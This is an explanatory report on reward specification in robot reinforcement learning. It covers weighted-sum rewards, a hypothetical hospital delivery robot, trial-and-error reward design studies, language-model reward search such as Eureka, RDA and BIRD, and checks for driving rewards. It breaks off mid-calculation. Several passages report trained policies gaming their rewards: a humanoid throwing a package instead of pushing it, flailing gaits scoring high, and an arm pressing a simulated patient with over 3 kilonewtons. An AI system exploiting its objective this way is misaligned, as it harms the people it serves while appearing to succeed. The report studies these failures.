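# Reward specification in robot learning: why the reward is treated as fixed and exact, and what happens when the intended reward changes

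## Reward functions and the pipeline that takes them as given

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. An engineer writes a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step of the robot's behaviour, and a learning algorithm searches for the behaviour with the highest total. Researchers have used the method to get four-legged and humanoid robots across rubble, beams and stepping stones, and have tried it for driving. Whatever the engineer wants from the robot has to go through that one rule. *MLREF* (2026), a paper on automating reward design, draws the consequence: the reward is the only task-specific signal in the training objective, so the choice of reward determines the behaviour that the robot learns. (The simulator and the algorithm matter too, but they carry no information about what the task is.)

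Reward specification, the work of choosing the reward function, gets much less attention than the algorithms do. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) counted four paragraphs in the field's standard textbook on how to do it when no measure of performance already exists. Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most researchers never face the problem, because they report results on benchmarks that come with a reward already written. Someone building a robot for a real hospital or building site has to write the reward themselves.

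### One robot, two routes

A hypothetical wheeled robot carries meals through a hospital. Its *state* is its position, its speed and what its sensors detect about nearby people. An *action* is a command to its motors, and a *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions. The reward function assigns a number to each step of a trip, and the *total reward* is the sum of those numbers. Control engineers usually work with costs, which are rewards with the sign flipped.

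Most robot rewards are weighted sums. The engineer picks *features* $\phi_i$, measured aspects of behaviour, and gives each one a *weight* $w_i$ that says how much it counts:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s,a)$$

Suppose the meal robot's reward has two features, seconds of travel and seconds spent within a metre of a person, with weights of −1 and −2. The direct corridor takes 40 seconds, 6 of them within a metre of a person, and scores −40 − 12 = −52. A detour takes 55 seconds, none of them near people, and scores −55. The direct corridor scores three points higher, so a policy that maximises this reward takes it.

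Suppose the patients and nurses mind close passes more than the engineer guessed, and a weight of −3 would capture how much. The corridor then scores −58, and the detour, still at −55, is the better trip. The reward with the −2 weight is the *proxy reward*, the one somebody wrote down. The reward with the −3 weight is the *intended reward*, which would capture what the people concerned want now. Nobody can observe the intended reward directly. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on adapting learned rewards to new situations, explains that this reward reflects a person's internal preference about how the robot should behave, so the robot cannot know it in advance.

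A wrong weight does not always matter. The two routes tie when a second near a person counts for 2.5, so if the true figure were 2.4, the engineer's 2 would be inaccurate but harmless. With a true figure of 3, the error is a case of *reward misspecification*, a difference between the proxy and intended rewards that changes which behaviour is best. The weight at which the routes tie also depends on the building. If the detour took 50 seconds, both rewards would favour it and the engineer's error would not affect the choice of route.

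*MLREF* states the designer's problem formally. Given an environment, a set of candidate rewards and a training algorithm, the designer looks for the reward $R$ whose trained policy $\pi_R$ scores highest on a fitness function $F$. The function $F$ represents the intended reward, but someone must already be able to compute it, and nobody can do that for the meal robot.

### Writing the sum

The usual pipeline runs in a fixed order: an engineer writes the weighted sum, trains a policy on it in simulation, freezes the policy and puts it on the robot. Real sums are longer than the meal robot's. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion*, trained a four-legged robot, ANYmal-D, and a humanoid, GR-1, to walk over gaps, narrow beams and stepping stones. Their reward has 14 terms for ANYmal-D and 16 for GR-1. Bohlinger and Peters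 (2026), in *Shape Your Body*, used one list of 23 terms for up to 50 different robots with two, four or six legs. A few of the terms, with penalties written as negative weights:

| Term | What it is for | He and colleagues, ANYmal-D | He and colleagues, GR-1 | Bohlinger and Peters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match to the commanded walking speed | the task itself | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Match to the commanded turning rate | the task itself | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
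| Trial ends early (torso hits something or tips too far) | avoiding falls | −200 | −200 | none |
| Change of action since the last step | smooth movement | −0.005 | −0.005 | −3.0 |
| Joint torque above 80% of its limit | sparing the motors | −0.2 | −0.002 | none |
| Foot sliding while on the ground | a natural gait | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Feet in the air together | no jumping | none | −5.0 | −1.0 |
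| Body away from its normal height | a normal stance | none | none | −30 |

Each weight reflects the units of its feature as well as the feature's importance, so the weights can't be read as a ranking of what matters. ANYmal-D's penalty on joint acceleration has a weight of only −0.00000025, but that weight multiplies a squared acceleration, which can be large. Some comparisons within a column do make sense. For ANYmal-D, the penalty for ending a trial early is as large as the reward for 40 steps of perfect speed-keeping.

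The formulas also involve less obvious choices. Both groups reward the robot for keeping to its commanded speed, using a bell-shaped curve that peaks at zero error. He and colleagues use $\exp(-e^2)$, where $e$ is the speed error in metres per second, and Bohlinger and Peters use $\exp(-e^2/0.25)$. When the robot is off by half a metre per second, the first formula gives 78% of the full reward and the second gives 37%. Both are reasonable, and what people want from a walking robot probably doesn't determine which one to use.

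A robot may still do something it is penalized for when the alternative would lose it more reward. GR-1 loses 5.0 for a step with no foot on the ground, as much as it earns for keeping perfectly to speed. Yet when a command left the real robot badly placed on a stepping stone, with no room to put its other foot down, it hopped, switched feet in the air and reached the next stone. It probably did so because a hop loses much less reward than a fall. The trade-off was a good one here, but it followed from the values assigned to the rewards and penalties, and the engineers had not spelled it out.

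Bohlinger and Peters sum every term of the 23-term reward except a small bonus for staying upright, and set that sum to zero whenever it is negative. Such clipping is usually meant to stop an untrained policy from learning to fall early to avoid accumulating more penalties. As a side effect, once the penalties in a step cancel out the tracking reward, further penalties in that step don't lower the reward.

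Rewards for humanoid walking have often had more than 20 terms, according to Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025). Such long lists may be unnecessary. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, they got two humanoid models walking with fewer than ten terms. They kept the speed and turning terms, a guide for how high to lift the feet, a small bonus for not having fallen, and a handful of penalties on posture and jerky control. So two quite different proxies can both produce a robot that walks well, at least as measured by walking tests.

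### Training, freezing, deploying

Training happens in simulation because an untrained robot falls constantly and a simulator can run thousands of copies at once. He and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated robots in parallel. They varied friction and body mass, added sensor noise and shoved the robots at random so that the policy would still work despite differences between the simulator and the real world. Training took six days for ANYmal-D on one data-centre processor and three and a half days for GR-1 on a high-end consumer graphics card. Seo and colleagues cut the training time for humanoid walking to 15 minutes on a single card of the same model.

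What the algorithm maximises is typically a discounted total, averaged over the trials that the policy $\pi$ produces:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, r_t\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. Bohlinger and Peters set it to 0.99 with 50 decisions a second, so a reward two seconds ahead counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Knox and colleagues regard discounting as an aid to learning and hold that, for a task with a clear end, the undiscounted sum of rewards is generally the right objective. Discounting is therefore another reason the quantity being maximised differs from the one people care about.

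When training ends, the engineer copies the fixed network to the robot. On ANYmal-D it runs on a single laptop-class processor. If the robot then misbehaves, the engineer revises the setup and trains again. In the cycle that Seo and colleagues describe, deployment reveals mismatches, such as inaccurate sensing or physics that the simulator left out, and the engineer improves the simulation and reruns the whole pipeline. In practice engineers also rewrite the reward, mostly by trial and error, but textbook descriptions of the pipeline omit this step.

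### What the pipeline assumes

The pipeline assumes that the designer can state the reward, that the stated reward is exact, and that it stays correct. Any one of these assumptions can fail and cause problems for a robot, even if the other two hold.

Specifying a reward means listing everything that matters, finding a way to measure each item and putting all the measurements on one scale. Knox and colleagues consider this task for a self-driving car, where the list includes progress, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, passenger comfort and effects on everyone outside the car. The people with a stake in the reward range from cyclists to regulators. An engineer may recognize good driving and still not know how many minutes of delay equal one hard brake.

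Treating the reward as exact is a stronger assumption than treating it as fixed. A feature missing from the sum has, in effect, a weight of zero, so the algorithm will sacrifice any amount of it for a small gain elsewhere. If the meal robot's reward omits noise, training treats a silent trip and a clattering one as equally good. Learning the weights from people doesn't automatically solve this. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) points out that the usual approach still needs somebody to specify the relevant features before deployment. Few engineers would defend their table as an exact statement of anyone's wishes. Several of its terms are *reward shaping*, extra reward that speeds up learning or guides the robot towards a method, and nobody wants a particular foot height for its own sake. But the optimiser works on the sum as written and doesn't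 distinguish these terms from the ones that describe what the engineer wants.

A reward that was exact when it was written can go out of date. The hospital may open a ward for patients recovering from falls, or decide that meals can wait at night. This report uses *reward shift* to mean a change in the intended reward after the proxy was fixed. The standard pipeline treats the reward as fixed, but some control research does plan for change. *Fast Non-Episodic Adaptive Tuning of Robot Controllers with Online Policy Optimization* (2025) assumes that a deployed robot may meet unpredictable changes in both its surroundings and its task, and lets the cost function vary over time.

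### A policy trained on a reward and a planner that computes with one

How much a reward shift matters in practice depends on where the reward is stored once the robot is at work. With a trained policy, it usually isn't stored anywhere. Training used the weights $w$ to find the network's parameters, and the robot carries only those parameters. He and colleagues list their network's inputs: the body's velocity and tilt, joint positions and speeds, the previous action and a map of the ground. The list omits the forces on the feet and the collisions of the shanks, both of which counted in ANYmal-D's reward, so the robot could not calculate its reward from these inputs alone.

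A planning robot keeps the reward in use. The common method is *model predictive control*, in which the robot carries a model of its own physics and, at each control step, searches for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward over a short horizon $H$:

$$\max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+H}} \ \sum_{k=t}^{t+H} R_w(s_k, a_k)$$

A robot under model predictive control carries out the first action of its plan, measures where it has ended up and solves the planning problem again. *Predictive Sampling* (Howell, Gileadi and colleagues, 2022) introduced MuJoCo MPC, an open-source tool that does this in real time and lets a user set up tasks interactively.

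If someone changes the weight on close passes from −2 to −3 in the hospital example, a planning robot takes the detour the next time it plans, provided it looks far enough ahead to compare the routes. A robot with a frozen policy keeps using the corridor until someone retrains the policy and installs the new one. That may take 15 minutes or six days of computing, plus whatever testing the hospital requires.

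Engineers accept this because planning requires a lot of computation while the robot is operating, when there is little time for it. Every plan has to be ready before the next control deadline, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains, and it can go wrong if the model or the estimate of the robot's state is off. Walking and handling objects are especially hard to plan because the dynamics change abruptly each time something makes or breaks contact. With a learned policy, the heavy computation happens during training. The trained policy then maps states to actions with negligible computation, according to *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026).

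The distinction between the two is not sharp. The walking policies above take a commanded speed and direction as input, so an operator can redirect the robot without retraining it. The operator cannot, however, raise the weight on protecting the motors or lower the weight on preventing foot slip. A robot may also combine a planner that picks the route with a trained policy that moves the legs, in which case a new weight in the planner's reward changes the route but not how the legs move. Some policies take the reward weights as an input, so users can change them later within the range covered in training. A planner cannot detect that its reward is out of date, and only responds faster once a person has noticed and changed it.

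### The case for holding the reward fixed

Treating the reward as fixed is not a mistake, because "the best policy" has no meaning without a measure of what is best. The standard formal model, the *Markov decision process*, therefore includes a single reward function, which lets theorists determine when a learner will find an optimal policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about changing the reward signal during learning, but even there the extra reward should leave the original objective unchanged.

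Fixed rewards also make results comparable. In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) trained a strong learning algorithm on many variations of the reward at once, with the reward's weights scaled up or down by as much as a factor of four. Performance rose by around 10% over 23 simulated control tasks. That figure is meaningful only because they scored the original and modified algorithms on the same unvaried reward.

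Knox and colleagues make the most careful argument, which is about what counts as a reason to change a reward. Suppose a simulated car loses so many points for a collision that the learner, still a bad driver, does best by never leaving its parking space. Reducing the penalty could fix this, but the penalty a learner can tolerate depends on how well it already drives, so the designer would have to keep changing it as the learner improved. The true reward, they write, "should not change as a function of the policy". They propose setting the collision weight at the level people would want on a real road and adding a separate, temporary shaping reward that softens the penalty early on and then fades out. They also worry that a designer who tunes the reward until one algorithm behaves well biases later comparisons in that algorithm's favour, and may have fitted the reward to one test setting.

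They accept that a designer may revise the reward in two ways after watching a robot learn. The designer may tune a shaping reward, because shaping is part of the solution and doesn't change the problem. The designer may also change the true reward if they have learned something from the robot's behaviour about what good performance is, but only to reflect what they learned.

Some changes to walking rewards pass this test more clearly than others. Seo and colleagues, like Bohlinger and Peters, start with light penalties and raise them to full weight as the robot improves, which is close to the temporary softening that Knox and colleagues recommend. Zhong, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *FT-WBC*, trained a four-legged robot with an arm on its back and cut the weight on walking speed from 1.0 to 0.7 when the arm came into use. That seems fair, because the task had grown. The change made by He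 and colleagues is harder to judge. After their first round of training, they added penalties on joint movement while the robot stands, to improve how it stood on real hardware. The reward table would look the same whether they had learned that they wanted a robot that stands still or were patching a policy that fidgeted.

When a hospital changes what it wants from a robot, the change fits neither of the permitted kinds of reward update very well. The designer correctly understood what the hospital wanted when the reward was written, but the hospital now wants something else. The argument against bending a reward to suit the policy is no reason to refuse this update, because the people the robot serves are the ones who want it.

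## Writing a reward by trial and error, by hand or with a language model

Engineers mostly find the weights in a reward by trial and error. They propose a reward, train a policy on it, watch what the policy does and revise the reward. They repeat this until the behaviour looks right or they run out of time. This loop is usually called *iterative reward design*. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward.

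Each step involves choices. The meal robot's engineer has to choose a training algorithm, its settings and the length of the run, as well as the reward, and decide whether to start from scratch or from the last policy. To judge the result, the engineer can look at the total reward, the sum that each term contributed, the number of meals delivered or a video, and these may disagree. If the robot passes too close to people, the engineer might raise the penalty from −2 to −3, widen the one-metre zone or add a penalty on speed. The cause might instead be too little training, and the engineer can't tell which it is from a video of the robot brushing past a nurse. If the reward was fine, changing it addresses the wrong problem.

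### A task with four numbers

Booth and colleagues studied the loop in Hungry Thirsty, a task small enough that they could check every answer. The task, which Singh, Lewis and Barto used in 2009, is a gridworld, a simulated floor of squares with some walls. Food is in one corner and water in another. An agent has 200 steps, and at each step it can move one square, eat or drink. It is hungry whenever it did not eat on the previous step. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. It becomes thirsty at random, with a probability of 0.1 per step, and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The aim is for the agent to be fed, meaning not hungry, on as many steps as possible.

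Unlike the meal robot's task, this one has an intended reward that anyone can compute: 1 for each fed step and 0 for the rest. Such a reward is *sparse*, meaning that it pays only for the outcome. A *dense* reward also pays for progress along the way. Every reward in the study consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

| Reward | Hungry and thirsty | Hungry, not thirsty | Fed, thirsty | Fed, not thirsty | Result |
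|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task itself | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Agent drinks when thirsty and otherwise eats |
| Best reward in the 2009 search | −0.05 | −0.01 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Highest score in a version of the task without a time limit |
| One expert's choice | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Works with food and water in adjacent corners; in opposite corners, the best policy never eats |
| Another expert's choice | −1.0 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1.0 | Best policy is to stay at the water and drink |

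### Rewards that suit one algorithm

A reward that works may work only with the algorithm its designer used. To see how common this is, Booth and colleagues built 5,196 rewards from nine values between −1 and 1. They trained agents on each with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the future reward of every action in every state. They varied the discount factor and the learning rate, which sets how far each new experience shifts the estimates. They scored every agent by the number of steps it spent fed, regardless of the reward it trained on.

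How well some rewards worked depended heavily on the setting. With [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], in the order of the table's columns, agents were fed for about 47 steps of an average training episode at a discount factor of 0.8, but for about 6 at 0.99. Overall, the rankings of rewards in different settings were nearly unrelated. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12. At 0.12, two settings agree on which of two rewards is better about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

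Changing the algorithm had much the same effect. Booth and colleagues took 107 rewards written by human experts and trained agents on each with four algorithms. One reward kept agents fed for 46 steps per episode with DDQN and almost never with A2C. They had picked that case for its extreme gap, which roughly halved over 30 further runs but was still large, at 28 steps against 3. The best reward differed for five of the six pairs of algorithms. The exception was A2C and PPO, which both did best on the plain task reward.

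The near-zero correlations may overstate the problem for a careful designer. The 5,196 rewards include many that nobody would write, and when two rewards both fail, their ranking after ten training runs each is more or less random. But experts wrote the 107 rewards, and those rankings didn't transfer much better, with tau between −0.08 and 0.25.

Booth and colleagues call a reward *overfitted* when it beats another reward in the setup the designer tested but loses to it across a wider range of setups. By that standard, the reward tables for walking robots should be treated as specific to the algorithms and settings used to develop them. An engineer who copies the 14 terms for ANYmal-D but trains with a different algorithm may get a worse robot and wrongly blame the algorithm. Booth and colleagues, like Knox and colleagues (the two groups overlap), recommend keeping the true reward separate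 from the shaping, which they would treat as another setting of the algorithm.

### Thirty experts and an hour each

For the other half of the study, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, had an hour each to train the best Hungry Thirsty agent they could. They chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and they thought aloud as they worked. Every algorithm on offer could learn from the plain task reward, so 0, 0, 1, 1 would have done. All but one of them added guidance anyway. (The habit seems widespread: in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 10 of 11 people who tuned a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft chose a dense one.)

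The experts tried 4.1 different rewards each on average. Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy under each final reward, so that poor training could not affect the results. 83% of the rewards led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. The assignment was to write a reward that worked for any placement, so 53% of the experts had failed to encode the task. The notebook they worked in moved the food and water at random for each new agent, so an expert who happened to get easy layouts could see a good result and stop.

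To measure overfitting, Booth and colleagues took the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and settled on one that worked in the easy layout. They retrained agents on all of those experts' rewards with three standard algorithms, and counted a final reward as overfitted if any reward its designer had discarded beat it by 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes with any of the algorithms. By this test, 15 of the 22 final rewards (68%) were overfitted. That figure needs care, because the required margin is only four steps per episode, and comparing several discarded rewards under three algorithms gives many chances to reach it. Some of the gaps were large, though. One participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

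### Scoring moments when the algorithm adds them up

The transcripts suggest that most of the invalid rewards came from scoring the four situations relative to one another, which experts did in 83% of the sessions. One expert gave 1 to being fed and not thirsty, as the best situation, and −1 to being hungry and thirsty, as the worst, then filled in the values between. But the algorithm maximises the sum of the rewards, so staying in a mediocre situation for 200 steps may earn more than working to reach a good one.

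Suppose a designer gives 1 for every fed step, 0.9 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for being both hungry and thirsty. An agent that goes to the water and stays there, drinking, collects 0.9 on nearly every step, or about 180 in all. (Random thirst may cost it a little. Even if it were thirsty a tenth of the time, it would earn 162.) An agent that does the task properly has to walk back and forth. Say it is fed for 120 steps, hungry but not thirsty for 40, and both for 40:

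$$120 \times 1 + 40 \times 0.9 + 40 \times 0 = 156$$

The agent that never eats earns more reward. The designer ranked the situations correctly but set the values 0.9 and 1 too close together. With $x$ in place of 0.9, staying at the water earns $200x$ and doing the task earns $120 + 40x$, so the task earns more only if $x$ is below 0.75.

That threshold depends on the layout. If the food is further from the water, the agent spends more of its time walking, and the split might be 60 steps fed, 70 hungry but not thirsty and 70 both. Doing the task then yields $60 + 70x$, and $x$ has to be below about 0.46. A reward that gives 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, like the first expert's in the table, can therefore work when food and water are in adjacent corners and fail when they are in opposite ones. During the session, that expert said that a positive reward for this state was "not the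 way to go", because the agent would collect it at the water and not look for food. Only 30% of the experts made any remark of this kind.

The reward from the 2009 search avoids the trap. Being hungry but not thirsty scores −0.01, slightly better than the −0.05 for being both, which is enough to guide a thirsty agent towards the water. But 200 steps in that state add up to −2, so the agent gains nothing by staying there. In the hospital, the corresponding mistake would be a bonus for every second the meal robot spends clear of people, which it could collect all day by parking in a store cupboard. Some kinds of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged, but the experts were adding guidance by intuition.

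We can't estimate an error rate for robotics from one gridworld. The participants had an hour, whereas a robotics team has weeks and can watch the real machine. But the participants chose only four numbers and had an exact definition of success, while the walking rewards in the previous section have 14 or more terms and no such definition.

People without training also struggle to write rewards, and choosing the numbers may not be the main reason. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) showed 15 people, recruited online, videos of simple robot tasks. The participants specified each behaviour once as a reward and once as a goal, a list of facts that should be true at the end. They got 53% of the rewards and 82% of the goals wrong. In the goals, they often included something that was true only midway, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it later puts down. In a follow-up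 with five people, the videos highlighted such changes, and the error rates fell to 33% for rewards and 27% for goals. In a further variant with 15 people, both rates were 33%. The samples were small, the tasks had no randomness, and writing a reward took longer than writing a goal (about 149 seconds against 82). Still, in both formats, people had trouble stating exactly what they had just watched a robot do. There is no obvious reason why they would avoid this problem when writing instructions for a language model.

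### Handing the loop to a language model

A language model can serve as the reward itself, so nobody has to write a formula. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 a description of the task, a user's examples of good behaviour and the outcome of a training episode, and asked whether the outcome met the user's objective. They converted a yes to a reward of 1 and a no to 0. In a simple bargaining game, one example with a short explanation was enough for accurate rewards, and accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points without the explanation. Their experiments used games and negotiations. A robot simulator that runs thousands of copies at once would have to query the model far too often.

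Robotics researchers therefore mostly have the language model write the reward as code, which a simulator can run with little compute. Later work followed the method in *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023). The system gave GPT-4 a one-line task and the simulator's source code, and GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate rewards as Python functions. The system trained a policy on each one and kept the candidate with the best task score. It then gave GPT-4 a record of how each term in that reward had changed over training, and GPT-4 wrote 16 revised versions. Each search ran for five rounds and produced 80 rewards, and the researchers ran five searches per task.

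The resulting rewards matched or beat human researchers' rewards on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average improvement of 52% on a normalised scale. Ma and colleagues trained with settings that earlier researchers had tuned for the human-written rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage in one respect. The new rewards often had little in common with the human-written ones. In a few cases the two were negatively correlated, and the new one still trained a much better policy. Starting the search from a human-written reward helped, even when that reward was poor. Ma and colleagues guess that designers generally know which variables matter but are less good at combining them, which fits what happened in the gridworld.

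Eureka does not address overfitting and may make it worse. It chooses the best of 80 candidate rewards by testing them with one algorithm and one group of settings, so it fits the reward to that setup far more thoroughly than a person could in an hour.

The search also needs a task score to rank candidates, and a policy can earn that score without doing the task as intended. In *RDA*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) asked for a simulated humanoid that walks up to a package, stands behind it, and pushes it to a target while keeping contact. The humanoid trained on Eureka's reward threw the package to the target instead, and it received full credit because the success measure checks only where the package ends up.

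RDA replaces the task score with a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images. The model breaks the instruction into subtasks, scores each from video of the trained policy and describes what went wrong. In one round of a box-pushing task, the humanoid leaned its torso on the box. The model detected only weak contact from the hands, and the revised code multiplied the reward for moving the box forward by the weaker of the two hands' contact readings. Pushing with the torso alone then earned no reward for progress. From early in the search, the policy succeeded at this task every time but scored only 0.30 for following the instruction. Later rounds raised that score to 0.68. Across four humanoid tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 to Eureka's 0.47, at a slightly lower success rate. However, these scores came from another vision-language model, so the evaluation may miss some of the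 same errors as the search.

### What thirty refinements added

By October 2026 the literature offered a long menu of variations. *R^2E* (2026), for example, gives language models specialised roles and keeps a permanent pool of the best rewards so far, and *ROOT* (2026) searches for rewards that produce behaviours a user has specified. Most such papers test their additions on their own tasks, with their own models and training code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces a benchmark, BIRD, that puts 14 published methods into one shared program. It divides the loop into five stages:

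| Stage | What happens | Typical choices |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | A language model writes candidate rewards from a task description | Whether to include the simulator's code; how much history to include |
| Verification | A program screens candidates before any training | Check only that the code runs, or also that it ranks known successes above failures |
| Training | Ordinary reinforcement learning on each candidate | Start from scratch or from the best policy so far |
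| Evaluation | A scorer grades each trained policy | Use the benchmark's own score or a model's judgement of video |
| Selection | The search keeps one or more rewards for the next round | Keep the single best, a population or a search tree |

The BIRD team compared six of the methods on up to 21 simulated tasks, using Claude Opus 5 to write every reward. Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search, and the sixth trained four. REvolve, which evolves several groups of rewards separately, did best on three of the four task suites, and RDA did best on the fourth. Otherwise, no method consistently beat any other.

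The team then switched 30 individual design choices on and off across nine tasks. Four clearly helped:

- giving the language model the last four turns of its history,
- summarising the feedback it receives,
- ranking candidates by task success,
- judging each reward by the snapshot of the policy that earned the most under that reward during training, and not by the final snapshot.

BIRD found no clear benefit from the simulator's source code or from feedback on individual reward terms, both central to Eureka. In 2023, Ma and colleagues found that removing the term-by-term feedback cut Eureka's average score by 28.6% on one group of tasks. A 2026 model may need less help than GPT-4 did, but BIRD did not vary the model, so this is a guess. BIRD also tested only nine tasks, which leaves wide error margins, so it could have missed a small benefit.

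Simple changes to RDA worked well in combination. The team tried 24 configurations on four tasks and settled on one that adds five choices. That configuration and a variant that ranks candidates by the benchmark's own reward took the top two places overall, with or without the tasks used in development. The team also tested different ways to divide 16 candidates into rounds, from one round of 16 to 16 rounds of one. The division made no difference on seven of ten tasks. On the other three, a single round did worst, so repeated rounds do help when the first attempts haven't already solved the task.

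None of this brings the written reward closer to the benchmark's own reward, which the team calls the *reference reward*. They measured the distance between the two on a scale where 0 means that both favour the same policies. Over five rounds on ten manipulation tasks, the policies improved, but the distance fell significantly in 1 of 40 combinations of method and task and rose in 10.

### High scores for strange behaviour

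The reference reward is a proxy, so the BIRD team also checked whether policies with high scores behaved as people would want. Two team members watched 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each. They rated how fully the policy completed the task and, for most clips, how natural it looked, meaning whether it did the task the way they expected.

On two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, 9 of the 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but the robots flailed and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. Two raters, both from the team, are weak evidence of what people in general find natural. The team supported the claim by hand-writing policies that hop along facing backwards or rock in place, which earned about as much reward as the learned ones. The reference reward for walking multiplies an upright posture, a forward speed near one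 metre per second and low control effort, and a robot can evidently do well on all three without walking in any ordinary sense.

A flailing gait in a simulator harms nobody, and a designer who cares only about speed might accept it. A case from another suite, Assistax, is harder to excuse. A robot arm had to scratch an itch on a simulated patient, and one policy that scored well on the reference reward at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The reference reward includes terms for contact force, so the problem was not simply a missing force term.

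Watching video would not reliably have revealed the problem. Human ratings of completion tracked the benchmark's score closely on simple tabletop tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.78, but only weakly on Assistax (0.36) and the humanoid tasks (0.26). Force is invisible on video, and speed is hard to judge in an ungainly robot. The vision-language model rated poor policies about as accurately as people did, but on high-scoring policies its ratings were off by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people. A search that uses such a model to rank candidates therefore gets a worse signal as its policies improve. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends giving the model measurements as well as pictures, which should help with force if force is among the things measured.

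Language models have made searching for a reward much less work. They write working code, try dozens of candidates and find combinations that experts miss. The search still has to rank the candidates by a success flag, a reference reward or a model's reading of one sentence of instructions, and any error in that ranking passes into the result. Human feedback can supply some of what the ranking leaves out. When Ma and colleagues had someone describe in words, round by round, what was wrong with a simulated humanoid's running, a large majority of 20 outside viewers preferred the resulting gait to the one from Eureka's automatic search, although the preferred gait was slower. The person wanted stability as well as speed, and the automatic score did not include stability. For the meal robot, a search could try 40 rewards overnight, but ranking the 40 resulting robots would require knowing how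 many seconds of delay patients and nurses would accept to avoid one close pass, which is the figure the engineer was guessing at when they wrote −2.

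## Checking whether a reward says what its designer means

A designer can find some mistakes in a reward on paper, before training a policy, by describing two trips, adding up the reward for each and checking whether the better trip gets the higher total. The meal robot's reward fails this check. A delivery by the corridor scores −52, but a robot that never leaves the kitchen spends no time travelling and scores 0. The engineer assumed that the robot would deliver the meal, and so gave no points for delivering it.

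Knox and colleagues developed exercises of this kind into eight checks. Their 2021 paper, published in a journal in 2023, applies the checks to 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for autonomous driving.

| Check | What the designer does | How to repair a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Look for terms that reward a way of driving and not a result | Move them to a separate shaping reward, use a provably safe form, or drop them |
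| 2. Order of preference | Take two trips that everyone would rank the same way and compare their totals | Change the reward until the better trip scores higher |
| 3. Risk | Find the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same, and compare it with the rate people accept | Change the reward to match |
| 4. Loopholes | When a trained policy keeps misbehaving in the same way, work out whether the misbehaviour earns reward | Stop rewarding it |
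| 5. Missing outcomes | List what people care about and look for each item in the reward | Add what is missing |
| 6. Double counting | Look for an outcome that two terms both measure | Separate the terms or remove the overlap |
| 7. Trial and error | Ask whether the tuning served the task or just one algorithm | Tune only the shaping, or only after learning something about the task |
| 8. Incomplete description | Write down the reward, the discount factor, the time step and what ends a trip | Publish all of it |

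A reward that fails any of the first four has a definite fault. Failing one of the others is a reason to look harder.

### Hints mixed in with results

Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence advises designers to measure what they want to happen rather than how they think the agent should behave. Most of the 19 driving papers did not follow this advice. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 used shaping, which rewards or penalises behaviour to guide the agent towards the desired outcome, and thought two more were arguable. The shaping terms rewarded overtaking, for example, or penalised changing lanes or straying from the centre of the lane. These habits are sensible on most roads, but a penalty for changing lanes also counts against a car that moves over to give a pedestrian more room.

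Terms that belong in a reward can also conflict. For example, a fuel penalty discourages a car from accelerating out of danger. Knox and colleagues answer that a correctly weighted fuel penalty would almost never outweigh the penalty for a collision, and that trading one real outcome for another can leave people better off overall. By contrast, an optimiser that gains reward from a shaping term such as lane-keeping may only make the drive worse.

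They studied ten of the papers in more depth, mostly by writing to the researchers. Eight of the ten used shaping. None of those eight described the shaping separately from the true reward, and only two acknowledged using shaping. One of those two, on a racing game, reported that its cars missed the best line partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

### A crash or a parked car

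To check whether rewards match preferences, Knox and colleagues compared the total reward for a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with the total for a car that stays parked. They could estimate both totals for nine of the ten papers, and in seven of those nine, the drive that crashed scored higher.

One of the seven is the reward that came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, in 2017. It gives one point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It takes off up to 2 points for being on the pavement, up to 2 for being in the wrong lane and, as Knox and colleagues read the damage scale, 0.00002 for wrecking the car. On a 1 km route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and crashes halfway scores

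$$500 + 3 - 0.00002 - 2 \approx 501$$

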